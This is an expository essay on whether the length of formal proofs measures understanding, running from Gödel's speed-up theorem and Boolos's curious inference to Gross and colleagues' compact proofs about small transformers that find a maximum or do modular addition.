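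This link does not hold in some other systems. In Martin-Löf type theory and related systems, such as the one behind Lean, the checker computes the values of expressions itself and treats two expressions as interchangeable if their values are the same. A proof can therefore state in one line that running a network on every input gives a certain accuracy, and the checker then has to perform all the runs. Measured in symbols, this brute-force proof would be among the shortest possible. For such systems, Gross and colleagues would count the steps the checker takes instead of the length of the text it receives.

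Gross gave Filan the slightly different condition of using a first-order system or else measuring checking time. But whether checking time must be measured depends on how much computing the checker can do for a single line. It can't depend on the order of the logic, because Isabelle/HOL is higher-order. The order of the logic has a different and much larger effect on length.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

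In first-order arithmetic, the words "every" and "some" apply only to numbers. Second-order arithmetic also allows statements about every set of numbers, third-order arithmetic about every set of such sets, and so on. Each system can prove things that the one below it can't. In 1936, Kurt Gödel claimed that some theorems of each system have far shorter proofs in the next one up.

Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the exact claim. Choose any computable function $g$, however fast it grows. There are then infinitely many theorems for which

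$$k > g(l)$$

where $k$ is the length of the shortest proof in one system and $l$ the length of the shortest proof in the next system up. If $g(l) = 2^l$, for example, a theorem with a 100-step proof in the higher system needs more than $2^{100}$ steps in the lower one. The same holds for any faster-growing function that a computer could calculate, so no formula can convert lengths in one system into lengths in the other.

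One way to prove this uses statements of the form "this system has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than $n$ symbols". The lower system can prove such a statement about itself for any particular $n$, but the proof gets longer as $n$ grows. The higher system can prove that the lower one contains no contradiction at all, and each particular case then follows with little extra work.

According to Buss (*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*), Gödel never published a proof of his claim, and it mattered a great deal whether length meant the number of symbols or the number of steps. Mostowski proved the claim for symbols in 1952, as did Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971. Parikh (1973) and Krajíček (1989) proved it for steps, but only in languages with restricted function symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in ordinary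 arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, 58 years after Gödel made the claim.

### Boolos's curious inference

Gödel's theorem says that extreme cases exist. The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete one in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses the two premises about D from above and three more, which define a function $f$:

$$f(n,1) = s1, \qquad f(1,sx) = ssf(1,x), \qquad f(sn,sx) = f(n, f(sn,x))$$

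The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has D. If the symbols refer to whole numbers, this is obviously true, because $f(5,5)$ is a whole number, 1 has D, and whenever a number has D, so does the next.

The difficulty is the size of $f(5,5)$. The first row of the function is $f(1,x) = 2x$ and the second is $f(2,x) = 2^x$. The third gives towers of twos, with $f(3,3) = 2^{2^2} = 16$ and $f(3,4) = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$. In the fourth row, $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is far larger. The obvious first-order proof works out $f(5,5)$ as a 1 with copies of s in front, then uses the second premise about D once for each copy. That proof could not fit in the universe. Boolos showed that every derivation in the first-order system he examined has at least $f(4,4)$ symbols, so a cleverer one would not fit either.

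His second-order proof does not require calculating $f(5,5)$. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) presents a version that goes roughly as follows.

1. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains $x$, also contains $sx$. Let $N$ be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. $N$ is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. By the premises about D, the things that have D form an inductive set. Everything in $N$ therefore has D.
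3. The first row of $f$ never leaves $N$. It starts at $f(1,1) = s1$, which is in $N$, and each later value is two steps on from the one before.
4. If row $n$ never leaves $N$, neither does the next row. It also starts at $s1$, and each later value comes from applying row $n$ to the value before it, which is already in $N$.
5. So no row that starts from a member of $N$ ever leaves $N$. In particular, $f(5,5)$ is in $N$ and has D.

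The same argument works for $f(100,100)$ and isn't noticeably longer. The argument depends on the definition of $N$, which refers to every inductive set. In first-order logic, one can't refer to every such set of the objects in Boolos's premises, but one could add axioms about sets, such as those of the first-order theory ZFC, and get a similar proof.

| System | What is counted | Length |
|---|---|---|
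| Boolos's first-order system | Symbols | At least $f(4,4)$ |
| First-order logic without lemmas | Steps | About $f(5,5)$ |
| Second-order logic | Pages | About one |
| Isabelle/HOL, Ketland's two versions | Lemmas | 18 and 14 |

The figure for first-order logic without lemmas comes from *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), in which Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the problem to programs that search for higher-order proofs. The programs failed without help, but once the researchers supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for $f(x,y)$ belonging to $N$, several found the necessary lemmas and a short proof. One program, E, needed only a few milliseconds for a version with a single combined definition. Almost all the difficulty of finding this proof was in thinking of a definition, which takes up a line or two of the finished text. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching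 Logic* (2026) uses the example to show students the benefits of a more expressive logic, since they usually learn only about its drawbacks, such as problems that no program can always solve.

Boolos also concluded that, since we readily see that his inference is valid, whatever happens in our minds when we do so can't resemble a derivation in a standard first-order system. Ketland's 2005 article gives more ordinary examples. In one, 100 people are in a room and each lives in one of the 99 houses in a street, so at least two of them share a house. This follows in first-order logic, but Ketland estimates that a derivation without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Non-mathematicians told him that inferences like this are obvious. He did not run an experiment, but one would very probably confirm what they said.

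These examples rule out proof length in an arbitrary system as a measure of how hard an argument is for a person. They are weaker evidence against using length in a suitable system, since Boolos's inference has a short proof in such a system and many people with some mathematical training can follow it. But someone has to choose that system, and the natural choice is the one closest to how people reason, when the measure was supposed to help find out how people reason.

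For compact proofs, the choice of system probably matters less. $C$ does arithmetic, which takes roughly the same amount of computation in any system, and most of the difference between systems affects $Q$. A stronger system could still matter if it let researchers prove that some $C$ requiring less computation never overstates a network's score.

### What lemmas save

A lemma is a statement that one proves once and then uses as often as needed. Lemmas can shorten the 1,024-step proof that 1,025 has D. The first lemma is that if $x$ has D, so does the number two places further on, which takes two uses of the second premise to prove. Two uses of that lemma prove a second one about moving four places, two uses of the second prove a third about moving eight places, and so on. The tenth lemma covers 1,024 places, and applying it to the number 1 completes the proof in 21 steps. The statements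 of the ten lemmas and the conclusion contain 3,070 copies of s, compared with 524,800 in the original proof.

To remove the lemmas, one replaces each use of a lemma with its proof. The tenth lemma becomes two copies of the proof of the ninth, each of which contains two copies of the proof of the eighth, and so on, until the proof has its original 1,024 steps again. Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut* and a proof without cuts *cut-free*. One can always remove the cuts from a first-order proof, but the proof can grow much faster than by this doubling. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of short proofs whose cut-free versions grow like towers of exponentials, which get taller as the original proofs get longer.

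*Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) has a related result about proofs that large numbers are "feasible", a property that works much like D. It traces how the influence of each formula spreads through a proof and finds that these paths must form loops when the proof is short. Removing the loops makes the number of steps grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

A proof also gets shorter if someone else has already proved its lemmas. If the tenth lemma is in a library, showing that 1,025 has D takes only one step. So proving the same fact from the same premises, by the same rules of logic, can take 1,024 steps, 21 steps or one. People who write proofs in Lean or Isabelle routinely use large libraries, and the number of lines in their files depends heavily on what those libraries contain.

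Both parts of a compact proof have something similar. When $C$ multiplies out a matrix once and stores the result for later, as in several of Gross and colleagues' proofs, the trace includes the multiplication only once. A lemma in $Q$ can shorten the trace even more. For instance, they prove that if a network of their design is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones, so $C$ can skip the varied inputs. Their measure doesn't count the length of $Q$, so the lemma makes the proof shorter by that measure however long the lemma's own proof is.

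### Hilbert's twenty-fourth problem

In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris that led to his list of 23 open problems. A note among his papers describes a 24th that he had considered including. The problem was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs, or a way to show that a particular proof is the simplest possible. Hilbert never published it. The historian Rüdiger Thiele rediscovered the note in 2000 and published a detailed account in 2003.

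Hilbert wrote that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof. If simplicity means the number of symbols in a fixed system, he was only partly right, because there is always a shortest length, lengths being whole numbers, but several proofs may share it. Someone who already has one proof could find a shortest one by testing every shorter text, though for all but tiny proofs there would be far too many texts to test.

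Later writers have mostly taken up parts of the problem. Thiele and Larry Wos, who worked on automated reasoning, connected it in 2002 with programs that search for simpler proofs. They allowed that a proof could be simpler in several ways, such as having fewer steps, fewer symbols or less complicated expressions. Hilbert had also wanted mathematicians to compare different proofs of a theorem until they could either derive each from the other or see exactly which assumptions and tools set them apart. Dominic Hughes took up this part in *Towards Hilbert's 24th Problem* (2006), where he used structures built from graphs to represent proofs in a basic kind of logic. Two proofs have the same structure if they differ only in bookkeeping, such as the order of independent steps. This helps decide when two texts contain the same proof, but not which of two different proofs is simpler.

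### Which lengths one can compare

Hilbert's phrase "under given conditions" is important because comparing the lengths of two proofs means little until someone states the conditions. Both proofs should establish the same theorem in the same system, using the same library of earlier results.

For compact proofs, the bound is part of the theorem. A proof that the digit network is right at least half the time needs only fifty correct runs, half as many as a proof that it is always right, but it requires no more understanding. Gross described this kind of proof to Filan as the baseline that any proof based on understanding has to beat. If the check for the digit 3 fails, the nineteen checks guarantee an accuracy of 0.93, and running the network on individual pairs would take 93 runs to guarantee the same. The comparison is fair if one converts both the checks and the runs into FLOPs. A proof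 with a tighter bound also proves every weaker bound, so it is clearly better if it is also shorter. But length alone can't rank two proofs when one is shorter and the other has a tighter bound.

Gross and colleagues used the same counting rules for every proof and tried each strategy on the same networks, so comparisons within their study meet the other two conditions fairly well. Comparisons between research groups would need more care, because a group that included the computation needed to find a singular value decomposition, or counted $Q$, would report a greater length for the same proof.

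## The argument that a shorter proof shows more understanding

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers. They devised 102 proof strategies, tried each one on 151 networks, and recorded how long the proofs were, how tight their bounds were, and how much of the mechanism they used. Gross told Filan that finding a proof of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network.

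### How the networks find the largest number

Each network receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and scores each of the 64 possible answers. It outputs the answer with the highest score. There are $64^4$ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, but the networks get nearly all sequences right.

The networks have a single attention step and produce their answer at the last of the four positions, so their calculation can be split into three parts. The first determines how much attention each number gets. The second determines what a number adds to the scores when it gets attention. The third is what the last number adds to the scores directly, without passing through the attention step.

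The attention part is essentially a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might get attention. Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this table into pieces, the largest of which is about 600 times the size of the next. In that piece the rows are almost identical, so the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number. Along each row, the attention score rises by an average of 1.24 points from one number to the next. The network turns scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. A 50 gets about 12 times as much as a 48.

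The copying depends on a second table, which shows how much each number adds to the score of each answer. Almost every number adds most to its own score, by an average margin of 22 points over the other answers. The exceptions are numbers below about 7, which cause problems only when all four numbers are that small. This happens in about one sequence in 8,000. The last number's direct contribution and the order of the numbers both have small effects.

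### How the mechanism shortens the proof

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The largest reduction in length from there requires understanding very little of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that it requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't need to use the fact that this is the largest number, because it treats everything else as possible interference.

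A mixture of other numbers can't interfere more than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. So for the sequence 50, 30, 10, 20, it is enough to check sequences that keep the 50 and the final 20 and fill the remaining places with copies of one number, such as 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 10, 10, 20. If the network gets all of these right, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it also gets the original right. Gross and colleagues call the resulting proof *cubic* because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Here there are 64 possible values.

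Shorter proofs have to use the fact that attention rises with size. In the network the researchers studied most closely, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. Copying a smaller number can add about 43 points to a wrong answer. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces those 43 points to about 13, still enough to change the answer. For a number three below, they are reduced to about 1. Once the other numbers are a few steps below the largest, it hardly matters which numbers they are, so the proof can treat them all as one case.

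The computation $C$ therefore takes a table of gaps as input. For each combination of a largest number, a last number and a count of smaller numbers, the table lists how far below the largest number the smaller ones must be. Most gaps are between 1 and 5. The proof counts about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong because one of their smaller numbers falls within the gap. But the number of cases grows only with the square of the number of values, so these proofs are *sub-cubic*.

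Other parts of the mechanism reduce the computation in a similar way. $C$ can assume the worst about the direct contribution of the last number once, instead of combining it with every possible largest number, because that contribution is small. A *low-rank* proof can compute the one simple piece that dominates the attention table exactly and set a limit on the rest without multiplying out the whole table. A *quadratic* version needs even less multiplication but gives a cruder limit. All the strategies compute the copying table in full, because none has a way to handle it with less computation.

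The table gives results for six strategies. The bounds are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. Unexplained dimensions, defined in the next part, are the values that a proof still has to look up.

| Strategy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 0.953 |
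| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 0.675 |
| Quadratic attention | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ | 0.316 |

Gross and colleagues also applied these strategies to 604 networks trained on longer lists or a wider range of numbers. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, a brute-force proof would take about $2^{148}$ FLOPs, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about $2^{29}$ FLOPs, runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

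This is an impressive result for verification, but it makes length harder to use as a measure of understanding. The cubic proof for twenty numbers relies on the same insight as the one for four, yet it is shorter than brute force by a factor of $2^{119}$ instead of $2^{22}$, because there are more possible inputs. We therefore can't compare understanding between tasks by how much shorter each proof is than brute force.

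### Unexplained dimensionality

To test whether shorter proofs show more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a separate measure of understanding. They used *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Some parts of a proof describe what the network does, and others treat it as a black box. Each black box adds to the total the number of values needed to list its outputs for every possible input. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 numbers and returns two real numbers adds 128.

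A brute-force proof treats the entire network as one black box, with 64 scores for each sequence:

$$64^4 \times 64 = 2^{24} \times 2^{6} = 2^{30}$$

The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of five tables. The attention, copying and direct tables have $64 \times 64$ entries each, and the two tables for the effects of position have $64 \times 4$ each. That makes 12,800 values in total, and the nearest power of two is $2^{14}$.

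The same count works for the hypothetical network that returns the larger of two digits. Brute force leaves 1,000 values unexplained, ten scores for each of the hundred pairs of digits. If attention depends only on the digit, the explanation based on attention and copying leaves 110 unexplained, ten attention scores and the hundred entries of a copying table.

When Gross and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other, shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. They call the correlation "suggestive", but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures largely count the cases that a proof has to enumerate. A black box with more entries takes more values to describe, and $C$ takes more operations to fill it in or search it. The two measures would therefore tend to fall together even if neither measured understanding. Lawrence Chan, a co-author, developed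 unexplained dimensionality to clarify the paper's main message, so it wasn't meant as an independent test.

Neither proof length nor the number of unexplained dimensions depends on whether the assumed structure is correct. A network with random weights also consists of five tables, so the cubic strategy would have the same length and leave the same $2^{14}$ dimensions unexplained, but the bound would be very poor. Any claim about understanding therefore also has to take the bound into account.

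The correlation also comes mainly from the large differences between brute force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the two measures sometimes disagree. Low-rank attention has about half as many unexplained dimensions as the basic sub-cubic proof, which suggests more understanding, but takes about twice as many FLOPs. Rounding may exaggerate the difference in FLOPs, since two nearly equal values can round to different powers of two. Avoiding the full multiplication also saves little computation when the tables have only 64 rows and the network's internal vectors have 32 entries, and checking the decomposition adds work. In the experiments with longer lists, the two strategies had the same rounded length. The disagreement is small, but it occurs among the proofs that use the most detailed explanations, where researchers would most need a reliable measure.

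### The premises of the argument

The experiment is easier to assess as a test of a general argument, which seems to need four premises.

1. A brute-force proof contains no understanding of the network.
2. A sound proof that is much shorter has to treat many inputs as one case.
3. This gives a good bound only if the network really does treat those inputs alike.
4. Knowing which inputs the network treats alike, and why, amounts to understanding it.

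The premise about brute force is hard to object to. Brute force works on any network with a finite number of inputs, so someone can carry it out without learning how the particular network works.

A proof gets shorter when it groups inputs or when each case takes less computation to check, so the claim that a shorter proof has to group inputs is only partly right. The cubic proof does both. It considers 178,816 combinations of a largest number, a last number and some copies of a third, about 94 times fewer cases than the 16,777,216 sequences in the brute-force proof. But it needs about four million times fewer FLOPs. The remaining factor of roughly 45,000 comes from doing less computation per case, since $C$ computes the five tables once and looks up the entries it needs, while brute force recalculates everything for each sequence. Storing the tables requires knowing how the network is built,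 but not what it has learned.

The premise holds up much better with twenty numbers. Reducing the computation per case could not make a proof with $2^{120}$ cases feasible, and grouping cases contributes a factor of about $2^{99}$ to the total saving of $2^{119}$. Gross told Filan that proofs can become compact only because networks don't treat every input specially, which is also why they can handle inputs they never saw in training. This must be right for large input spaces, but for small ones a fairer baseline would be a brute-force proof that also stores its tables.

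### How much of the bound comes from structure

There is direct evidence that a grouping has to match the network's real structure to give a tight bound. It comes from proofs that replace the attention table with its single largest piece. Among networks compared under the same strategy, the more that piece dominated a network's table, the tighter the bound tended to be. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the piece's dominance explained about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. Since the proofs being compared were the same length, the better bounds came from a better match between the explanation and the network.

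But the bound also depends on algebra. Gross and colleagues used what they call the "mean+diff trick" to raise the sub-cubic proof's average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 without changing the rounded length or unexplained dimensionality. The trick helps when $C$ has to find the smallest possible value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ without trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. The simplest approach is to add the smallest value of $f$ to the smallest value of $g$. This is safe but may be far too pessimistic, because the two smallest values may occur at different values of $y$.

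For example, suppose $f$ is 10 when $y$ is odd and 0 when it is even, while $g$ is −10 when $y$ is odd and 0 when it is even. Their sum is always 0, but the separate minimums add up to −10. The trick is to calculate the average of $g$ for each $y$, written $\bar g(y)$, and move it into the other term:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] \;+\; \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

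In the example, both terms on the right are 0, so the limit is exact. In general, it works well if $g$ depends much more on $y$ than on $z$.

The trick does use some understanding, since the researchers learned by studying the networks which quantities hardly vary. But someone who tried it in every possible place and kept the best results would get the same improvement without learning anything about attention. Another change of method had an even larger effect. In a proof that approximates the direct contribution of the last number, a better way to limit the leftover error raised the average bound from about 3 in a million to 0.633, again with the same rounded length. The earlier bound guarantees only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The bound rose about 200,000-fold, but this does not show that the researchers understood the network that much better.

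A poor bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the algebra loosened the bound. A good bound is more informative because a valid proof cannot establish anything false about the network, so the proof's assumptions must be close enough to the truth to guarantee that level of accuracy.

### Who does the understanding

Even if a short proof depends on real structure, people may not understand it. The cubic proof guarantees 95% accuracy without stating that attention rises with size, which most people would consider the central fact about the mechanism. The shorter proofs use this fact, but not the fact that attention scores rise almost in a straight line. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that an automated search for compact proofs can't be expected to report such details when the proof doesn't need them.

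A proof can also use the results of a search without the search counting toward its length. For example, a simple program to find the table of gaps would take longer than the brute-force proof. A person who knows the mechanism can see why most gaps are small, but a program could find the gaps by trial and error, and the checker needs only the numbers.

The experiment shows that understanding helps people find short proofs, but it provides limited evidence that understanding is *required*, because the researchers worked out the mechanism first and then used it to build the proofs. To test whether short proofs can be found without understanding, one would have to search for them automatically and then examine what, if anything, can be learned about the network from the successful ones.

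There is also some evidence that short proofs *provide* understanding. In one strategy, $C$ replaces each row in the table of the last number's direct contributions with the average row. The bound hardly changes, which implies that this contribution doesn't depend much on what the last number is. Someone could learn this fact about the network from the proof. But Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also did not test readers, so their results don't show whether people learn more from the shorter proofs than from the longer ones.

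### Why small errors can make a proof long

The converse of the argument is that anyone who understands a mechanism should be able to give a short proof of what it does. The main difficulty is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention table shows how these errors arise.

The table is the product of four matrices of weights. After removing the simple patterns from each matrix, the researchers were left with numbers that look random and barely affect the answers. By the usual standards of interpretability, these numbers are noise. Gross told Filan he thinks removing everything except the main pattern from the attention table slightly improves the network's performance.

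A proof still has to show that the leftovers don't combine to change the answer. Multiplying the four leftover matrices together would show whether they do, but $C$ has to avoid that much multiplication to keep the proof short. It therefore has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The table below shows how much this assumption loosens the limits for one network. The figures are limits on how far the leftovers could change the attention score of one number relative to another. The network divides these raw scores by $\sqrt{32}$ before it turns them into shares, so its preference for a number over the one just below it is about 7 points in raw scores.

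| How $C$ limits the leftover error | Limit | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | About a quarter |
| Multiply part of it out and limit the differences within rows | 7.94 | About 1 |
| Combine the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | About 6 |
| Limit the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | About 14 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | About 390 |

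The true error is too small to make a 49 look like a 50. The methods that need the least computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of weights, can't rule out an error of 14 steps or even 390. An error of 390 steps would exceed the difference between 0 and 63, so that limit is useless. With the limit of 97, a proof that also approximates the direct contribution guarantees an accuracy of only 0.29 for this network.

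The mechanism is the same in every row of this table. A person who knows that each step up in size multiplies attention by about 3.4 can predict the network's behaviour very well, and can confirm that the noise is harmless by deleting it. But they have no short argument that the noise *has* to be harmless. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some simple mechanisms will never have short proofs.

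Gross's answer is that an explanation has to account for what doesn't happen as well as what does. He gave Filan the analogy of explaining how a person grows. Besides describing the processes of growth, one would have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that could stop them, and some poisons are lethal in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend little time on this second task.

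This is a good reason to want proofs for safety, where one unexpected interaction may matter a great deal. It is a weaker reason to measure understanding by their length, because people can understand how children grow without being able to list the poisons. The second task also accounts for nearly all of the length. Gross said that "essentially all" of these proofs deals with error terms, while checking what the idealised network would do takes very little computation. Replacing the idealised mechanism with a slightly simpler one would therefore hardly change the length, but finding a better way to limit the noise would reduce it considerably.

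There may be ways to reduce the problem. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, and he would also be interested in accepting a probable guarantee instead of a proof. Noise is harder to deal with when it comes from a part that is useful elsewhere, since one can't simply remove that part. Retraining would make proof length a better measure of understanding for the new network, but would not give a short proof about the original one.

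### Why more understanding goes with looser bounds

Across all the strategies, proofs that use more of the mechanism tend to give looser bounds. The average bound falls from 0.9992 for brute force to 0.953 for the cubic proof and 0.702 for the best sub-cubic one. Yet within a single type of proof, the bound is tighter for networks that fit the explanation better. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

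The term "paradox" fits only loosely, because the two trends involve different quantities. Within one strategy, the explanation is more faithful to some networks than to others, while different strategies vary in how much of the explanation their proofs use in place of the actual weights. A proof that replaces more of the weights with a simple pattern loses more detail and has to use the worst case for everything it leaves out. A better explanation can therefore improve the bound at a given length, even though shorter proofs have looser bounds overall.

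The researchers offer two interpretations of the loss. One is that compression always loses something unless the network is exactly as simple as the explanation, so bounds would get looser no matter how well people understood the network. The other is that loose bounds are a sign of gaps in the researchers' understanding. Gross gave some support for the second view when he told Filan that whenever he couldn't make a proof shorter, he looked more closely and found something he had not understood. His example came from networks that do modular addition.

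The copying table may be a similar case. "It copies the number" is perhaps the easiest part of the explanation to follow, but it is the part for which no strategy found a short proof. Gross and colleagues note that the parts they couldn't shorten seem to be the ones they don't understand mechanistically. The network has to distinguish 64 numbers using internal vectors with only 32 entries, and "it copies" doesn't explain how. Here the length of the proof does seem to have shown that the explanation was less complete than it sounded.

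But if researchers treat every loose bound as a sign that they have missed something, no result could count against the claim that understanding leads to short proofs. The leftover noise in the attention table is a plausible counterexample, since there may be nothing more to understand about it. To tell whether a bound is loose because they missed something, researchers would need a measure of understanding that doesn't come from the proof, such as how well people can predict the network's mistakes.

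### Causal scrubbing and the case for proofs

Filan asked Gross why he doesn't test explanations with *causal scrubbing*, an existing form of ablation. Researchers randomise everything that is unimportant according to the explanation, then check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Gross's first objection was that "the whole network" is a perfect explanation by this standard, since it leaves nothing to randomise.

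Someone could get around a penalty for the number of parts in the explanation by defining a single part that runs the whole network. Filan suggested compressing the description of what each part does and counting the bits. Gross replied that if a network finds the largest number perfectly, the shortest description is that it computes the maximum, which leaves out how it does so.

Compact proofs handle all three cases better. The whole network counts as an explanation, but it leads to the brute-force proof, which is the longest. Defining the network as a single part doesn't shorten the proof, because the checker still has to do all the work inside that part. Confirming "it computes the maximum", like confirming the rule "give the larger" for the digit network, takes as many runs as brute force. Gross describes this as the difference between compressing the network and compressing the *trace*,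 the record of everything the network computes on all its inputs.

This is a strong argument for proof length over the alternatives Gross considers, at least for catching empty or incomplete explanations. It doesn't show that length measures how *well* someone understands an explanation that has passed the test. Gross doesn't reject causal scrubbing altogether. He thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like causal scrubbing, but would also count the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts and to check that the network agrees.

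### When the reader is none the wiser

Filan raised the most direct objection. An AI system might learn to produce compact proofs about a large model, and he might read one and feel that he understands the model no better than before. Gross conceded that this could happen, but he thought the proof would still have achieved something important by showing that a compact explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate that explanation from the language of mathematics into the language of the reader's brain.

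He is optimistic about the translation. The proof might have to be very compact, and it might help to separate the account of the idealised network from the argument that the real network matches it. After that, the only deep difficulty he expects is that some explanations will be too long for a person to keep in mind. He thinks people could learn the rest.

That last step is a claim about people. It assumes that length is the main obstacle to understanding a proof, but a short argument may still be hard to understand if it depends on an unfamiliar idea or an unexplained table of numbers. One could test the claim with existing proofs. Some readers would study the argument for the cubic proof and others the argument for the sub-cubic proof, and both groups would then predict which sequences the network is most likely to get wrong. The sub-cubic argument suggests that these are sequences in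 which the two largest numbers are close together. If Gross is right, the readers who studied that argument should give this answer more often than the other group.

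## Comparing rival explanations by the proofs they give

All 102 proof strategies for the largest-number networks drew on one explanation of how those networks work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim more broadly that compact proofs can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. If so, a better explanation of a network should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound than a worse explanation of the same network. Two studies let us check this, because they examine networks for which other researchers had already published explanations.

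### Modular addition as an area under a curve

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that do this correctly for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. These networks place each number on a circle at several *frequencies*. At frequency 12, each step from one number to the next moves 12/59 of the way round.

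The attention step in these networks averages the positions of the two numbers. If one is at 40 degrees and the other at 100, the average lies in the direction of 70 degrees. The sum belongs at 140 degrees, so the next layer has to double the angle. That layer has 512 *neurons*. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (an operation called *ReLU*), and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 59 possible answers.

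Earlier researchers had found that the layer doubles the angle, but they treated the layer as a black box and checked what it did by running it on every input. Nonlinear layers are hard to analyze. A series of linear steps can be combined into a single table, as the attention calculation was in the largest-number networks, but ReLU prevents this.

Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the weights. Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own offset $\phi$, an angle that determines which inputs it responds to. A second angle determines which answers it favours, and this is almost exactly twice the first. Together, the neurons for one frequency approximate an integral:

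$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\,\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is the frequency times $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one of the rectangles that together approximate the area under the curve. Its offset sets the rectangle's height, and its weights set the width.

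This greatly reduces the computation needed to check the layer. Some algebra shows that the slope of the curve is never more than 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. The top of a box can therefore differ from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's offset. Adding up these differences gives a maximum error that holds for every input, so one calculation replaces 3,481 runs. By Yip and colleagues' formulas, which ignore constant factors, brute force takes about 228 million operations for this layer. The proof takes about 69,000, or roughly one per parameter plus one per input.

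The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral. An error bound of 1 would be worthless, because estimating every integral as zero would do just as well.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Maximum error that the proof guarantees | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed error bounds are non-vacuous, but 11 to 16 times the true error. They also cover only part of one layer, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

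As with the largest-number networks, the result depends on how the algebra is done. ReLU$(x)$ equals half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the table covers only the $|x|$ half, since the other half is linear and easy to handle separately. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to ReLU as a whole, using the same explanation of the network, it beat the estimate of zero for only three of the four frequencies, and not by much.

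### Why the boxes fit so well

The proof assumes the worst-case error for every box and adds these errors together. In the real network the errors partly cancel, because places where the boxes are too crowded lie next to places where they are too sparse. Yip and colleagues can describe this effect but don't know how to compute it efficiently. They say the guarantee is loose because they don't completely understand the numerical integration.

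The accuracy is not simply a result of even spacing either. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring offsets vary almost as much as their average size, with a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. There is still no explanation for why these particular points and widths approximate the integral to within a few per cent. The loose guarantee at least points to a specific question about the network, unlike the random-looking noise in the attention tables.

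The pattern held in most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of the networks, the main frequency of every neuron's inputs matched that of its outputs. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the true errors were below 0.1 for 82% of these frequencies. For that 82%, the guarantee was typically a little under half the error from estimating zero.

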